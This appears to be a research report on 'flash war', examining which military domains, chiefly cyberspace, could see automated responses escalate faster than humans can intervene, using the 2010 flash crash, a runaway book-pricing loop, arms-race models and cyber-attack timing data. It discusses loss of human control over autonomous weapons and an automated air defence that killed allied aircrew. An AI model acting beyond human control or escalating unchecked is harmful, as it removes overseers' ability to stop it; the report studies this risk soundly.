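# Which military domains run at machine speed, and where a flash crash could happen in war

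## What happened in the 2010 flash crash, and why do people fear the same in war?

A flash crash is a sudden market collapse and rebound in which automated traders react to one another faster than people can step in. The best-known one struck US markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. A flash war is the feared military counterpart, in which opposing automated systems escalate a conflict (raise its intensity, scope or political stakes) before people can stop them. Nobody has seen a flash war yet, and the case for worrying about one rests largely on the analogy with markets.

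### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The standard account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), a joint report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees shares. Markets were nervous before the crash. Bad economic news was coming out of Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were already struggling to find buyers, as Chilton (2010) recalled in *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner. Share indices stood more than 4% below the previous day's close.

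At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large investor began using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The investor wanted to protect shares it already held against a fall in price. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule is reasonable in a calm market, since heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

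On 6 May this rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within milliseconds and rarely hold what they buy for long, bought the first contracts. A few minutes later they wanted to sell them, but there were few longer-term buyers, so they sold the contracts to one another repeatedly, and each trade counted as volume. The finance scholar Pete Kyle concluded in a set of slides that the huge jump in volume made the sell program sell faster, which probably pushed the price down further (Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*). The program sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes. By 2:45:28 the waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level.

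Terrence Duffy, who chaired CME Group, the owner of the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade, described the last moments of the fall to a Senate committee. Duffy (2010) testified that several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts, and the price dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second. The drop triggered a safety mechanism in the exchange's software, which halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

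Shares took longer to recover. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between linked markets, had carried the disruption to other venues within minutes. The share exchanges had no equivalent of the five-second pause, and CME Group pointed out that shares kept falling steeply after the futures had stopped. CME had an interest in crediting its own pause, but the timing supports its account. Each trading firm did have a safety threshold in its own system. WatersTechnology reported that these thresholds tripped and many firms held back from trading, leaving almost nobody to fill the remaining orders. Some orders went through at placeholder prices, either below a penny or as high as $100,000. According to passages of the joint report reprinted by TraderPlanet, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were affected. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported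 that the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points and closed 348 down.

One very large sale, made without regard to price, set off the crash, and the programs reacting to it made the crash faster and worse. The popular version, in which machines reacted to one another and crashed the market, is therefore about half right. Chilton found no single culprit, and Kyle calculated that the fast traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

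The 2010 crash happened in a market organized differently from a war. More than 250 firms, with some 9,000 user IDs, were active in the E-mini during that hour. They all traded on one electronic venue, where every program could read the same price at the same moment, and the venue's owner could halt them all at once without their consent. The halt at 2:45:28 came in time because the owner had set the rule for it beforehand, so nobody had to assess the situation first. This common halt worked after individual firms had made things worse by pulling out to protect themselves. A war usually has two sides or a few, no shared venue, and nobody with the power to freeze both armies for five seconds. Its losses are also permanent, whereas most of the Dow's fall had reversed by the close.

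### Price jumps that no person could have stopped

The 2010 crash took minutes, long enough for people to watch it and join in. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) looked for crashes too fast for that, using price records of many US stocks from 2006 to 2011, accurate to the millisecond. It counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when a price rose in the same way. It found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about a dozen per trading day. One of the crashes it illustrates lasted 25 milliseconds. Short events were far more common than long ones, with roughly ten times as many lasting between 100 and 200 milliseconds as between 900 and 1,000.

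The sizes of market movements over longer periods tend to follow a power law, in which doubling the size of an event always divides its frequency by the same factor. Crashes and spikes lasting more than about a second fitted this pattern well, but the fit broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs around 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and an ordinary person needs about a second to notice a cue and act on it. Johnson and colleagues took the break to be the border between a market of people and machines and a market of machines alone.

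They also built a model to explain it. Imagine *N* traders who all watch the last *m* price movements and pick a strategy that has lately done well. In the model there are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies to choose from, and everything turns on the ratio

η = 2^(m+1) / N.

When η is above one, there are more strategies than traders, so few traders do the same thing at once. Typical price swings then grow with the square root of *N*, so quadrupling the number of traders doubles the swings. When η is below one, traders crowd into the same strategies and swings grow in proportion to *N*, so quadrupling the number of traders quadruples the swings. Programs that must act in milliseconds have to be simple and use little memory of past prices. That makes *m* small, pushes η below one, and produces sudden jumps.

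In the model, a price collapses because many programs happen to make the same move at once. People fear a different mechanism in war, in which the sides retaliate against each other.

There is also a weak joint in the evidence. Johnson and colleagues had no record of who made each trade; they inferred the absence of people from the timing, and acknowledged that other explanations might need data on traders' identities to rule out. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, took up the question with later data, 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and another 100 in 2021, and compared them with their group's earlier results for 2007 and 2008. Using nearly the same definition they counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. (A single stock, American Airlines, supplied 444 of the latter on one day, during that January's short squeeze.)

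Henrichs and colleagues found that a single gap in the quoted prices often accounted for most of a jump. The gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell tended to widen before the event began, and the biggest jumps came with little trading. This suggests a brief shortage of orders, in which traders cancel their standing offers and an ordinary order then moves the price across the gap they leave. People and programs can both cause this. The pattern also barely changed between 2007, when people still did a good part of the trading, and 2021, when programs did nearly all of it. The researchers concluded that reactions among fast traders did not appear to be responsible, although they lacked the full list of standing orders and did not rule out other mechanisms.

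A market can certainly break faster than anyone can respond. It is much less certain that markets usually break because programs trigger one another, which is what a flash war would require. The better evidence that programs can do this comes from 6 May itself and from the case of a textbook about flies.

### From flash crash to flash war

In April 2015, as governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* made an early statement of the argument, using the example of a textbook sold on Amazon. In 2011, two booksellers had let programs set their prices for *The Making of a Fly*. One program charged 1.27059 times the other's price, and the other charged 0.9983 times the first's, so each full round raised the price by about 27%. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $23 million after a little over fifty rounds, and the real price did pass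 $23 million. Two opponents, each responding by rule to the other's last move, are a closer model of war than thousands of traders. But the price took weeks to climb that high, so anyone who looked could have stopped it, and eventually one of the sellers did.

Defense One discussed the flash crash alongside a nuclear false alarm. In September 1983 the new Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system and thought five was an implausible number for a real attack, so he did not pass the alert on. Defense One called a person in his position a "human circuit breaker" and warned that weapons that remove such people could start a "flash war".

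The essay named cyberspace as an especially dangerous domain, where defences that automatically strike back at an intruder could set each other off. It also raised a difficulty that the market analogy tends to hide. If one side notices the exchange of attacks and switches off its counterattacks, it is exposed to an opponent who may not have done the same. With no way to enforce a mutual stop, each side has a reason to keep its machines running even after it understands what is happening.

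Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, analyzed the engineering side of this worry in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He sorted systems by what a person can do. With a human in the loop, the system stops after each task and waits, so a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If nobody can observe the system and correct it in time, the human is out of the loop.

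How much damage a failing system can do depends on how hazardous its task is and how long it runs before someone corrects it. A person on the loop always needs some time to do this, because the signal has to arrive and the person has to notice the problem, work out what is wrong, and choose a remedy. The weapon keeps engaging during that delay, so a stop button is a real safeguard only if the weapon is slow, and offers almost no protection if it is fast. In Scharre's extreme case, the weapon continues until its magazine is empty. If other weapons of the same type share the flaw, they may all fail together, which is perhaps the nearest military equivalent of Johnson's crowded strategies.

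Scharre listed unintended escalation among the dangers, but his categories are types of control, which apply equally to a submarine or a drone. His book *Army of None* (2018) was more specific. One part, titled "Flash War", has a chapter on an arms race in speed and another on autonomy in cyberspace. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he wrote that militaries were racing to automate drones, missiles and cyberweapons. He then warned about battlefields in general, which lack the circuit breakers that can halt trading in a stock.

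### The decision cycle

The "loop" in these phrases is a cycle of decisions. The best-known version comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and strategist, who divided a combatant's work into four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Observing means collecting information, and orienting means making sense of it using experience and expectation. The combatant then decides and acts, which changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. Boyd argued that a side that completes its cycles faster keeps changing the situation before the other has made sense of it, so the slower side is always responding to a situation that no longer exists. Soldiers call this getting inside the opponent's decision loop.

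It is also the main military reason for automating. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) traced the attraction of "machine speed" to this ambition and credited the phrase to Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence. Machine speed here means that systems complete several actions and responses before a person with authority can intervene.

Two opponents' cycles interlock because each side observes what the other does. If programs orient and decide for both sides, each automated response can trigger the next in a closed loop. However, automation mainly shortens those two middle steps, since a sensor still needs something to detect and a missile still takes time to fly.

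### Swarms, speed and the sceptics

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) gives the most detailed scenario in this literature. Two adversaries in a severe crisis have deployed swarms close to each other. Swarms are groups of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate among themselves rather than each following its own operator. Their control software must react to signs of attack within a split second, by evading or perhaps by shooting first, since a swarm that waits may not survive. One swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and reacts, and the other side's swarm responds to that reaction. Neither military could have tested how the two swarms would interact, because neither has access to the other's software.

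Altmann and Sauer applied their claim only to cases where both sides have such weapons, since an adversary without them cannot take part in the loop. Later retellings often omit this limit. They also noted a limit to the comparison with 2010: circuit breakers can work on an exchange because an authority enforces shared rules, and international politics has no such authority. They credited circuit breakers with halting the crash on the New York Stock Exchange. The pause shown to have worked was in Chicago, but this hardly affects their argument. In the 1983 alarm and others like it, people had time to check because missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers take hours, but swarms facing each other at close range would leave no such time.

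Besides swarms, the article mentions two more domains by quoting Work, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only "in things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare". He added that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider. Electronic warfare is the use of radio energy to jam, deceive or locate an opponent's radars, links and navigation, and the defence against this. The domains where Work expected to delegate decisions are also a good first guess at where a flash war could start.

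Michael Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills", in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, is centrally about speed. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of his talk on the same work, he asked how autonomous weapons might affect arms races, deterrence and wartime escalation, focusing on their faster operation and the reduced human control over battlefield choices. The summary mentions no specific domain. His 2026 article is mostly about nuclear weapons, and it presents the doubters' case fairly. Militaries want systems that work, and leaders dislike limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate, so they have reasons to keep the riskiest decisions for people. He wrote that evidence about what they will do in practice is "nascent" at best.

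A more sweeping dismissal came in 2018 from *AI and Autonomy in War*, published by CNA, a US research organisation that works for the military. It judged that common fears either were out of step with the technology or ignored how forces use weapons, as one part of a larger process. The risks it called low were civilian casualties and friendly fire, which are failures within one military's operations, while the flash-war argument concerns what happens between two militaries.

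Some who accept the argument have proposed a circuit breaker for war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* (2025) proposed an "escalation metric", based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and kinds of weapon, and a treaty obliging states to build in an automatic pause when it rises too fast. Its three authors, one of them a serving US Army officer, conceded that an aggressor might win by staying under the threshold. Their examples are Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land between Poland and Lithuania, and Chinese paratroopers heading for Taiwan. In both, a commander has minutes to decide while a program recommends options. The commander may defer to the program under time pressure, which is a danger, but a different one from being unable to intervene at all.

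That shift from milliseconds to minutes recurs throughout the argument. Of all the domains, these writers name cyberspace most often. They work out one scenario for swarms, mention electronic warfare in passing, and include drones and missiles in a list, yet they usually warn about "war" or "the battlefield" as a whole. A jammer can respond to a radar pulse within microseconds, while an army may need weeks to move a division, about a trillion times as long. People have time to intervene over most of that range.

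## What must be true of a military domain for automated responses to run away?

For automated responses to run away, each side's response has to provoke the other, and the responses have to grow. Speed alone isn't enough, since a machine can respond within microseconds for years without setting anything off. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input, and note that it can dampen a disturbance as well as amplify it. In their account, feedback loops also lead to ordinary wars, and a flash crash is distinguished by its speed.

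### Five conditions

An automated exchange can run away in a given domain only if all five conditions below hold. These conditions are a working test made for this report, not an established standard, and another analyst might define them differently.

1. Both sides respond automatically. If one side waits for a person to approve each response, the exchange moves at that person's pace.
2. The loop time is much shorter than the intervention time. Loop time runs from one side's action, through the other side's automated response, to the first side's next action. Intervention time is how long a person with authority needs to notice the exchange, judge it and stop it.
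3. Each response triggers the other side's next response, which makes a closed loop. A gun that destroys an incoming rocket does not close the loop if nothing on the other side reacts to the loss.
4. The gain exceeds one. Gain is the average size of a response relative to the action that triggered it.
5. Nothing runs out early, whether ammunition, targets or bandwidth.

The gain is the hardest to establish from outside, since neither side can read the other's software. Something must also make responses grow, because a program that returns exactly what it receives has a gain of one. In Defense One's imagined cyber exchange, the growth comes from automatic "redlines", thresholds beyond which a defence widens its retaliation to new networks. People do not always escalate like this. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, cites war games and surveys by the researcher Erik Lin-Greenberg,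 in which the loss of a drone drew milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. A program would make that distinction only if someone had programmed it to.

### How quickly an exchange grows

With loop time *T* and intervention time *H*, about

n = H / T

exchanges pass before anyone can stop them. If each exchange is *G* times as large as the one before, the last is larger than the first by a factor of

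G^n.

*G* is the gain over a full loop. Each loop contains one response from each side, so *G* is the product of the two sides' gains.

Suppose that *G* is 1.1 and that a person needs 60 seconds to intervene. These numbers are illustrative and describe no real weapon.

| Loop time | Exchanges in 60 seconds | Size relative to the start, G = 1.1 | Size relative to the start, G = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
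| 1 second | 60 | about 300 times | 0.2% |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 1.8 times | 53% |
| 30 seconds | 2 | 1.2 times | 81% |

The same mild tendency to escalate produces a 300-fold increase in one case and a barely noticeable one in another. Halving the loop time squares the growth, so a half-second loop would reach about 93,000-fold. A 30-second loop could match the 300-fold figure only if each exchange were about 17 times as large as the last. The right-hand column shows that when the gain is below one, a faster loop dies out sooner, so speed is dangerous only in a loop that already tends to grow.

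The formula treats *G* as constant, but with physical weapons it rarely stays constant for long. Even the failing weapon in Scharre's extreme case stops once its magazine is empty. A launcher with 16 missiles that fires one at first and then, on average, 10% more each time runs out by about the tenth salvo, which is only 2.4 times as large as the first. Radio pulses and data packets do not run out like this, although a side can still run short of bandwidth or of targets worth attacking.

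### The textbook that cost $23.7 million

The runaway price of the book *The Making of a Fly* is a clear example of this arithmetic. The biologist Michael Eisen reports in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that when a member of his laboratory tried to buy a copy, two sellers were each offering a new one, the cheaper for $1,730,045.91. The next day both prices were close to $2.8 million, and by that evening the more expensive copy cost $3,536,675.57.

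Eisen watched until he had worked out the rules. Once a day the seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. One full loop therefore multiplied the price by

1.270589 × 0.9983 ≈ 1.268.

Eight loops at this rate multiply a price by 6.7, which raises $3.54 million almost exactly to $23,698,655.93, the peak that Eisen recorded on 18 April.

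Each seller's pricing rule made sense on its own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin because it would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order. The loop grew even though profnath's gain was below one, because bordeebook's gain was high enough to outweigh it. A military that programs its own weapons to respond with restraint therefore cannot be sure that the exchange will shrink.

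The price ran away even at this slow pace because nobody was watching, which stretched the intervention time to weeks. The runaway depended on the ratio of *H* to *T*. At one loop per second, the same rules would have taken the price from $135 to its peak in under a minute, and watching would hardly have helped.

The price spiral ended on 19 April, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97. One seller's correction was enough because the other's program copied it, and going first did the seller no harm. Armed opponents can't be sure that the other side will follow if they de-escalate, or that going first will be safe.

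### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what became of them. In the basic model, two countries have arms levels *x* and *y*, which change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + u

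dy/dt = lx − by + v

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The terms with *a* and *b* are brakes, which Richardson called fatigue, and stand for the burden of keeping up one's own forces. The constants *u* and *v* are standing grievances. (Richardson used other letters for these.)

If the second country's arms stayed fixed, the first country's would settle at x = (ky + u)/a, where dx/dt is zero. Each extra unit of the rival's arms therefore eventually adds *k/a* units to the first country's own. Likewise, the second country adds *l/b* units for each of the first's. The gain over a full loop is the product of these ratios, *kl/ab*. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive the matching result from the equations: the balance is stable if *ab* is greater than *kl* and unstable if it is smaller. If it is unstable, a push upwards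 from the balance grows exponentially.

An arms race can run away without hostile intent. If *kl* is greater than *ab*, two countries with no grievance can still race each other once their arms have passed a certain level. Richardson suspected that much of what people call aggression is really defensiveness, and two purely defensive programs could escalate in the same way. In another version of the model, each side reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, and arms levels always settle. A program that aims only to match its opponent is thus much safer than one that aims to stay ahead. Smith adds that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair among them is stable, so a test that pits only two systems against each other could miss the instability.

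Richardson tried the model on the years before 1914. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. The excess over a base of £195 million fitted a growth rate of about 0.73 a year, roughly doubling each year from £4 million to £94 million. The fit is striking but rests on four data points, and growth of this kind does not prove that the alliances were responding to each other. Smith notes that an arms industry inside each country, or a shared fear of some third country, could produce the same curve. Later studies have found little evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan were a partial exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

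Richardson wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments do stop to think, which may be one reason the equations fit them poorly. Because a program with a fixed rule does not, the model may suit automated weapons better than the arms races it was made for, although testing this would require data on such weapons responding to each other. The model also has no limit on resources, which economists had to add later. Smith observes that an unstable race could in principle end in bankruptcy instead of war.

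### Perrow's normal accidents

Richardson's equations leave out the people who might step in, and the sociologist Charles Perrow offered a theory of why they sometimes cannot. In *Accidents, Normal*, he distinguished two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. Complexity means that the system's parts can interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that there is little slack, because steps follow in a fixed order, delays are impossible, and the only buffers are those the designers put in. *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the theory by the US health agency AHRQ, defines tight coupling as a process having to finish within a certain period once it starts. When a system has both properties, small failures can combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because such a system cannot escape them,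 even if they are rare.

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which then shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Perrow counted four failures, each of which the operators could have handled on its own. The operators followed their training and made things worse. More than half the core melted, and Perrow wrote that all of it could have melted without the insight of a newcomer who arrived about two hours into the accident.

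Tight coupling shortens *T* and complexity lengthens *H*. Perrow also described a dilemma over who should have the authority to intervene. Fast processes need central control, because only people at the top can see the whole system, but unexpected interactions need control lower down, where operators can see what is going wrong. He found no easy way to have both. Militaries face the same problem when they decide who may switch off an automated defence.

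There are good reasons not to apply Perrow's theory to war as a whole. His chart of systems put military early warning among the complex, tightly coupled ones, but "military adventures" among the loosely coupled. He was also reassured that date errors in the year 2000 caused many isolated failures but did not bring down computers worldwide, as many had feared. He concluded that his theory fits single, hard-wired systems better than the loose links between them. Two opposing militaries are normally separate systems with such loose links, but a closed loop of automated responses would join parts of them into one tightly coupled system that neither side had designed or tested.

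*Machine Failing* (2024) raises a different objection, that Perrow's theory can make avoidable failures look inevitable. In 1991 a Patriot missile defence battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 US soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error had grown in the battery's computer as it ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the system for so long. Complexity and coupling were present, yet ordinary diligence would have prevented the deaths. The objection has less force against a runaway exchange, because each side controls only half of the faulty system and cannot repair it alone.

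### Fast weapons, fast decisions and fast interaction

Warnings about machine speed often conflate how fast a weapon travels, how fast a machine decides to use it, and how fast the two sides act on each other. Scharre separates the first two by comparing two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM is a high-speed missile that flies for about four and a half minutes, and a person launches it at a particular radar. The Harpy is a drone and flies more slowly, but it can circle for more than two and a half hours, search a wide area for radars, and decide to dive into one without human approval.

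Neither weapon creates a fast interaction by itself, because each can attack only one radar and a person has to launch the next one. The Harpy may still be hard to stop, since its operators might be unable to recall it, and a fault could lead it to a wrong target over a much larger area and for much longer than the HARM. Scharre therefore rated its potential for damage higher. That danger is serious, but it comes from one side's weapon acting alone. A flash war requires the opponent's machines to respond, and this side's machines to respond to them. The two booksellers had that kind of interaction, with automatic decisions on both sides and one loop per day.

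### How long people take to intervene

The time a person needs to intervene depends on what they have to understand and who has the right to act, so no single figure would be meaningful. The available figures come from laboratory findings and incidents, and they give only orders of magnitude.

By Johnson and colleagues' figures, an ordinary person needs about a second to notice a cue and act on it. This is a minimum, and it applies only to someone who is already watching and knows what to do.

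Judgement takes longer. In 2009 ice disabled the airspeed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. Scharre reports that the pilots took 11 seconds to recognise the loss of airspeed readings. The aircraft was still flying normally at that point. Although the pilots had correctly diagnosed the fault, they then misread the aircraft's behaviour and stalled it, killing all 228 people on board. The time operators need to judge a situation therefore ranges from about ten seconds, for trained people facing a single clear fault, to the two hours it took at Three Mile Island.

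People may not intervene even when they have enough time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British aircraft, killing both people aboard. According to Hammond and colleagues, the operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it. People are also poor at watching for rare errors in a machine that usually works. The Forge describes an Eastern Airlines crew in 1972 who were so absorbed in a faulty indicator light that they did not notice their aircraft slowly descending on autopilot. It crashed in the Florida Everglades, and 101 people died. When people wrongly trust a machine or do not notice its error, the intervention time is in effect unlimited.

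Political leaders respond even more slowly. A leader has to receive a report, consult others and consider what the opponent meant. The short flight time of a nuclear missile can force a leader to do this in minutes, but it usually takes hours or longer. After Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, then cancelled it with less than an hour to go because of concerns about escalation and proportionality. The United States instead launched cyber-attacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries.

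Machine speed is therefore relative to the person who has to intervene. If an alert operator can end an exchange in ten seconds, only loops of about a second or less can repeat many times before the operator acts. If the decision belongs to a head of government who needs an hour, a loop of several minutes is already fast. A five-minute loop would run twelve times in that hour, and responses that grew by 10 percent each time would roughly triple. Delegating the power to stop an exchange shortens the intervention time without slowing any weapon.

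An exchange over Syria on 10 February 2018 shows how escalation can unfold when people make the decisions. In The Forge's account, an armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down, then bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel struck air defences and military positions near Damascus in return. Each side's action provoked the next, and the stakes rose. But people on at least one side were choosing each step, and the exchange moved slowly enough for Russia to intervene and calm it.

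## How fast do attackers and defenders act on each other in cyberspace?

Some steps in a cyber operation take less than a millisecond and others take months, and most of the slow steps come between one side's attack and the other side's retaliation. Programs can attack and defend faster than people can follow, which helps explain why writers on flash war name this domain so often. But an exchange between two states can escalate out of human control only if the victim's programs also strike back and the attacker's programs respond in turn.

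An operation usually starts with a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended. The attacker writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to get into one machine, then moves to others until it reaches something worth stealing or disabling. The defender tries to notice the intrusion, contain it by blocking traffic or cutting off machines, and repair the flaw with a patch. If the defender retaliates, it does so after these steps.

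### Finding and repairing a flaw

AI systems can now write patches for software flaws within an hour. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven systems searched 54 million lines of code for 63 flaws the organisers had planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54 of these and patched 43, averaging 45 minutes per patch and about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The contest rewarded patches and accurate bug reports, and the systems did not attack each other.

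Getting a patch onto every machine that needs it takes far longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that health-care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability and other sectors take 60 to 90, citing Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped to run the contest. Owners have to check that a patch won't break anything, and a hospital can't switch off a vital system whenever a new patch arrives.

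Attackers have become much quicker. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the announcement of a flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. The average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker also projects one minute by 2028, but this extends a very steep trend a long way. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a review of the break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated, puts the average at minus seven days, which means attackers were on average using a flaw a week before a patch for it existed. The two averages count from different moments and probably cover different flaws, so they do not contradict each other.

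Both figures describe a race in which attackers try to use a flaw before defenders repair it. A shorter race means more break-ins, but it doesn't make the two sides' programs respond to each other any faster. An attacker who starts a week before the patch is not responding to the defender at all.

### Spreading from machine to machine

Once an attack needs no human operator, it can spread in seconds. The clearest case is still Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its growth from traffic logs at several networks. The whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet. An infected machine sent copies to random addresses without waiting for replies, as fast as its connection allowed,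 at an average of about 4,000 a second.

These numbers roughly explain the worm's speed. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, and at least 75,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, so about one copy in 57,000 found a victim. At 4,000 copies a second, each infected machine would infect another every 14.3 seconds, and the infected population would double about every

14.3 × ln 2 ≈ 10 seconds.

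Moore and colleagues measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. The true number of vulnerable machines may have been well above 75,000, which would account for some of the difference. At the measured rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 after about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes. But growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies were clogging the networks, and Slammer took nearly ten minutes to reach 90% of vulnerable machines.

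Many sites began to filter out the worm's packets within an hour, which is quick for people. But an hour is more than 400 doubling times, and Slammer had infected almost every machine it could long before the first filters were in place. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic. Slammer contained no destructive code, yet it led to cancelled flights and cash-machine failures by overloading networks and knocking out database servers. It could spread in minutes only because so many owners had still not installed a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier.

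The Slammer worm spread out of control, but it wasn't an exchange between two sides. Infected machines sent out more copies of the worm, and no program struck back at its author. It kept growing until it ran short of bandwidth and then of machines to infect.

Intruders who move step by step through a particular network are slower. Security companies measure their speed by breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine accessed to another. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminals at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes. CrowdStrike sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in alarming figures. Its breakout times also cover only criminals, who may operate differently from a military.

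Data from Mandiant, another vendor, provide a partial check. Some criminal groups break in and hand their access to a second group. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Only 9% of Mandiant's investigations followed this pattern, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The short time also reflects preparation more than quick reactions, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the original break-in.

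An alert security team can still cut off the first compromised machine before a 29-minute breakout, but only a program could stop a 27-second one. This is a strong reason to automate defence. It is weaker evidence for a flash war, because breakout time measures only the attacker's speed, and the defender may not have responded yet.

### Detecting and containing an intruder

Defenders often take weeks to notice a break-in. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days. For espionage, the median was 122 days, and some intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days. They hid it in routers and similar devices that cannot run ordinary security software. In about half of all the cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from someone outside the organisation.

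States are behind much of this espionage, and they would also be the parties to a flash war. A government cannot retaliate for an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Sabotage is easier to spot, because power grid operators know at once when the grid has gone down, but they still need time to establish whether an attacker caused it.

Containment can be almost instant if the defender has already given a program a rule for what to block, but the program may block something important. The Slammer worm was easy to filter because it used a port, a numbered channel for network traffic, that little else relied on. Moore and colleagues warned that if it had used the ports for web pages or for looking up internet addresses, filtering could have done more harm than the worm. An attacker might therefore be able to trick an automated defence into cutting off its own side's communications. That would be a serious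 failure, but it wouldn't harm the attacker, who would have no reason to retaliate, so the exchange would stop there.

More flexible defensive programs choose among several actions, such as changing a firewall's rules or isolating a computer. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a review from the US Army Cyber Institute, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) describe AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves) that make such choices quickly after training in simulated networks. The agents struggle when a network differs from those they trained on.

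Arranged by duration, the steps range from a fraction of a millisecond to more than a year:

| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A machine with Slammer sends one copy | 0.25 milliseconds on average | Moore and colleagues |
| Slammer doubles its victims | 8.5 seconds | Moore and colleagues |
| A criminal reaches a second machine | 27 seconds at the fastest, 29 minutes on average | CrowdStrike |
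| An AI system submits a patch | 45 minutes on average | DARPA |
| A victim detects an intruder | 14 days (median), 122 for espionage | Kutscher |
| An organisation patches a vulnerability | 60 to 90 days, 491 in health care | Infosecurity Magazine |

Retaliation is absent from the table because its timing depends much more on political and legal decisions than on software.

### Machines that attacked each other

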